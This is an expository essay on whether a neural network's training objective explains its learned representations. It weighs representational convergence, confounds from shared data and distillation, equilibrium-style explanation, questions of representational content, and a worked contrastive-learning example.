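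Even the weak use applies only to an optimum that the system can reach. Kangaroos might do better if they ran on two legs, but they are unlikely to evolve to run, because the first changes towards it would make them worse at getting around. Training may miss good solutions in a similar way. The evolved networks from Picbreeder draw a skull in a very regular way that gradient descent from random weights didn't find.

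### Could something else have made the networks alike?

When networks do converge, their objective may not be the reason. Large models learn from many of the same web pages, most of them are transformers, and some are trained to imitate other models (distillation). The people who build them also share ideas about what a good model is. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want systems that reason like humans, and that some methods succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. If these choices ruled out most alternatives from the start, agreement among the resulting networks is weak evidence that the alternatives would have produced similar representations.

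Distillation is the clearest case of similarity between networks that are not independent. A student network is trained to match its teacher, so the two are expected to be similar. A survey that treats students such as the smaller DINOv3 models as independent networks partly counts the same network several times.

Convergence might also come from how the training data were collected. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, point out that standard photographs record only the light that human eyes can detect, usually from about human eye level. Sound recordings cover the range of human hearing, and all of the data come from one planet. A structure that appears in all these data might therefore reflect human bodies or conditions on Earth. Ramidi and Scharp also suggest that common losses impose their own structure on representations. InfoNCE, for example, spreads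 representations out over a sphere, which might make separate networks easier to map onto each other. This suggestion supports the view that the objective explains convergence, but it weakens the claim that networks are converging on reality.

The defender can reply that experiments have tested some of these causes. In small networks, changing the photographs affected what they learned about as much as changing the seed did. Changing the objective seemed to have a much larger effect. Architecture alone hardly made untrained networks alike.

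Shared data may not be a rival explanation either, if different datasets describe the same world. Ramidi and Scharp themselves argue something similar, that words, pixels and sounds occur together in similar patterns because people experience the corresponding things together. For instance, "mountain" and "trail" appear in the same texts because hikers come across both.

This answers the worry about shared web pages well, but it shifts much of the explanation from the objective to the data. It also doesn't address shared research taste, because the experiments used standard architectures and optimisers. The Picbreeder networks, which came from a very different process, were strikingly different inside.

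### Knowing why without knowing how

Even if the objective explained which inputs a network treats as similar, it would still be unclear how the network tells inputs apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, a mechanistic explanation identifies the organised parts that work together to produce an outcome. We can know that a network places dogs near wolves without knowing which neurons respond to fur or what later layers do with that information. In the modular addition experiments, networks that got every sum right could follow either the clock or the pizza procedure.

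Defenders answer that "why" and "how" are different questions. Cao and Yamins say explicitly that task constraints answer the "why" question. They want an explanation of the brain to include both a mechanism and a way for people to make sense of it, and they offer task constraints for the second purpose. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* likewise notes that people who think networks explain vision can admit that the explanation is incomplete.

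Potochnik's example of Harris's sparrows shows how two such explanations can coexist. A flock has dark and pale birds, and the dark ones nearly always drive the pale ones away from food. One biologist might explain the mixture as an equilibrium. Dark birds get more food but risk injury from each other, while pale birds get less food but avoid fights, so in the right proportions both do equally well. Another biologist might study how genes and surroundings together determine a bird's colour. Neither explanation includes the other. In *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, Potochnik (2007) argues that optimality models have a permanent role in the study of evolution and that genetic models will not eventually replace them.

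This shows that the objective helps explain a network, but it isn't the whole explanation. Someone who wants to correct an error by changing a few weights also needs to know the mechanism. Similarly, even if the equilibrium explanation of the sparrows is still useful once we know the genetic details, it doesn't make those details redundant.

### Inputs that hardly affect the loss

A training loss is usually an average, so inputs that are rare in training have little influence on it. Suppose that a certain kind of input makes up a share $q$ of the training examples, and that network A's loss on those examples is higher than network B's by $\delta$. If the networks do equally well on everything else, their average losses differ by

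$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = q\,\delta$$

If $q$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is 10, the difference is 0.00001, so training would put almost no pressure on network A to change. A similarity test would probably miss the disagreement too, because a random sample of 1,000 inputs has only about a one in 1,000 chance of including such an input. Metamers are a more extreme case, since they lie outside the training data.

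The defender can reply that every equilibrium explanation has a limited scope. The temperature of an office explains the temperature of coffee that has sat there for hours, but not of freshly poured coffee. Potochnik counts information about scope among the main benefits of these explanations. Engineers can also widen the scope by adding unusual inputs to training. Adversarial training, for example, made metamers more recognisable.

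That is reasonable as long as we know where the scope ends. This is easy with coffee, but the training objective gives little guidance about which new inputs fall within the scope. The network that copied the first of two equal numbers and the one that copied the second both had a perfect loss, so the loss could not reveal that they would disagree on unequal numbers.

### What are the representations about?

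Most machine-learning researchers use "representation" to mean a vector of activations. Philosophers usually mean a state that is about something and can be wrong about it. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that convergence in activations doesn't show that networks represent the structure of reality in the philosophers' sense.

They rely on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. If a state were about whatever it correlates with, this one would be about "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and it wouldn't be an error for it to occur in response to the horse. So something other than correlation has to determine that the state is about dogs.

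Similarity scores determine even less about a network's representation, because they compare kernels, and a kernel contains only relations between inputs. In the earlier world with only sun and rain, one contrastive learner could represent sun by 0.83 and rain by −0.83, while another did the reverse. Their kernels would be identical, so nobody could tell from the kernel alone which number stands for sun.

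Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie what a state represents to its function. In Ruth Millikan's version, a state represents what it evolved to indicate. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a problem for this view. Swampman is an exact copy of a person, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, and because it has no evolutionary history, its states would represent nothing. Nicholas Shea's more permissive theory allows functions to arise when a system learns from feedback, so a trained network could have them.

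They also seem wrong to think that the null calibration of Gröger and colleagues shows the disjunction problem at work in practice. Calibration only removes chance similarity, so even if two networks had a perfect calibrated score, we still wouldn't know whether a given state is about dogs alone or about dogs and badly lit horses.

Ramidi and Scharp more directly criticize the inference from shared structure to reality. They separate five claims that Huh and colleagues conflate: that a shared structure exists, that it is growing, that it is accurate, that its accuracy is increasing, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. Evidence for the first claim is not yet evidence for the last. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, such as the words for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons do not exist. Words like "hot" partly describe the perceiver,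 since room-temperature water feels cold to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold water.

The defender can make a strong reply by dropping the metaphysical claims. Landau and Keren accept that one can read the Platonic hypothesis modestly, as a claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. That would be enough to explain why networks place inputs where they do. Huh and colleagues also allow an "event" in their theory to be anything that links observations, even if it has no physical meaning, so a picture of a dragon and the word "dragon" could belong to the same event. Ramidi and Scharp's claim that the theory can't model such cases is therefore probably too strong.

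If Shea is right, the objective may even help determine what a network's states are about, because it provides the feedback the network learns from. But the same loss can serve different tasks, so the data must also contribute. Landau and Keren add that content depends on how the rest of the system uses a state. They conclude that finding out what a large language model represents requires a detailed analysis of its mechanisms, which explaining the network by its objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

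### Three versions of the thesis

The claim that the objective explains the representation can mean several things, and the evidence bears on each differently. Each version of the claim should also be stated with the property it is meant to explain, such as broad neighbourhoods, exact distances or individual features.

| What supposedly explains the property | What would count against it | An example |
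|---|---|---|
| The objective alone | Well-trained networks with the same loss function differ in the property because their data differ | Image classifiers with the same loss and the same images had lower CKA when their labels overlapped less |
| The objective and the data | Well-trained networks with the same loss and data differ because of their architecture or training procedure | Networks switched between the clock and pizza algorithms when their attention setting changed |
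| The objective, data, architecture and training procedure | Well-trained networks with the same recipe differ because of their random seed | Only about 1% of neurons in GPT-2 medium had a close match in copies with other seeds |

All three versions fail for some properties but can hold for others. For instance, the comparison of Pythia models with different seeds suggests that the full recipe explains close neighbours about as well as distant ones.

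Potochnik offers a test that makes these judgements more precise. An adequate explanation should give the event about the same probability as its complete causal history does:

$$\Pr(E \mid C_{\text{expl}}) \approx \Pr(E \mid C)$$

Here $E$ is the event, $C_{\text{expl}}$ is the causal information in the explanation, and $C$ is the full history. Suppose the event is that two linear autoencoders agree on distances. Their objective and data don't determine its probability, which may be close to 0 or close to 1. If we add that training used weight decay, agreement becomes nearly certain, given enough data. Even the full training recipe isn't enough to predict a BERT classifier's accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects, because that accuracy varied widely with the seed alone.

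Adding factors makes the thesis more plausible but less useful. An equilibrium explanation is appealing because it covers many different histories at once. If it depends on the architecture, the optimiser, the weight decay and the size of the initial weights, it covers far fewer networks. If it also depends on the seed, it covers a single run and is no more general than a history of that run.

### A contrastive learner as a test case

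Contrastive learning is the most favourable case for explaining a network by its objective alone, because its best possible kernel has an exact formula, pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. The objective explains this formula, but it doesn't explain the representation by itself, because calculating distances also requires the frequencies of events. Fisher's formula for the sex ratio is similar. It holds for any species, but calculating a particular ratio requires knowing the resources needed to raise a son and a daughter.

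We can test the objective and data together by imagining a world with sun, rain and hail. Two observations close in time are both sun with probability 0.33, both rain with probability 0.23 and both hail with probability 0.04. Sun and rain occur together with probability 0.14 in each order, while rain and hail, and sun and hail, each have probability 0.03 in each order. Three in five training pairs are positive.

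The table compares two networks trained with this loss on these data, each at the lowest loss it can reach. One can give its vectors any length, while the other rescales every vector to length one in a final step, as many contrastive learners do.

| Network | Distance from rain to sun | Distance from rain to hail | Nearest to rain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors of any length | 1.16 | 1.52 | Sun | 0.655 |
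| Vectors of length one | 1.38 | 1.33 | Hail | 0.660 |

Rain has a higher PMI with hail than with sun, so the second network places rain nearer to hail. In the first network, hail has a long vector because it tends to recur close to itself, and this length puts it far from everything else. Both networks have the same loss function and data, but the difference in architecture changes which event is nearest to rain.

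The second network hasn't reached the true minimum, but its loss is less than 1% higher, and rescaling is a normal design choice. A better defense of explaining the networks by their objective is that their disagreement depends on how we measure distance. If we rescale the first network's vectors to length one before comparing them, as Huh and colleagues did for vision and language models, hail is nearest to rain in both networks. Here the objective and data explain which event is nearest by angle, but not which is nearest by ordinary distance.

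With the architecture included, the theory predicts a single kernel for each network, so runs that differ only in their seed should produce the same distances between vectors if training reaches the minimum. Two such runs with equally low losses and clearly different distances would count against the prediction. Even the full recipe does not determine what each neuron responds to, because rotating all the vectors leaves the loss unchanged. Which neuron responds most strongly to rain, for example, can depend on the seed.
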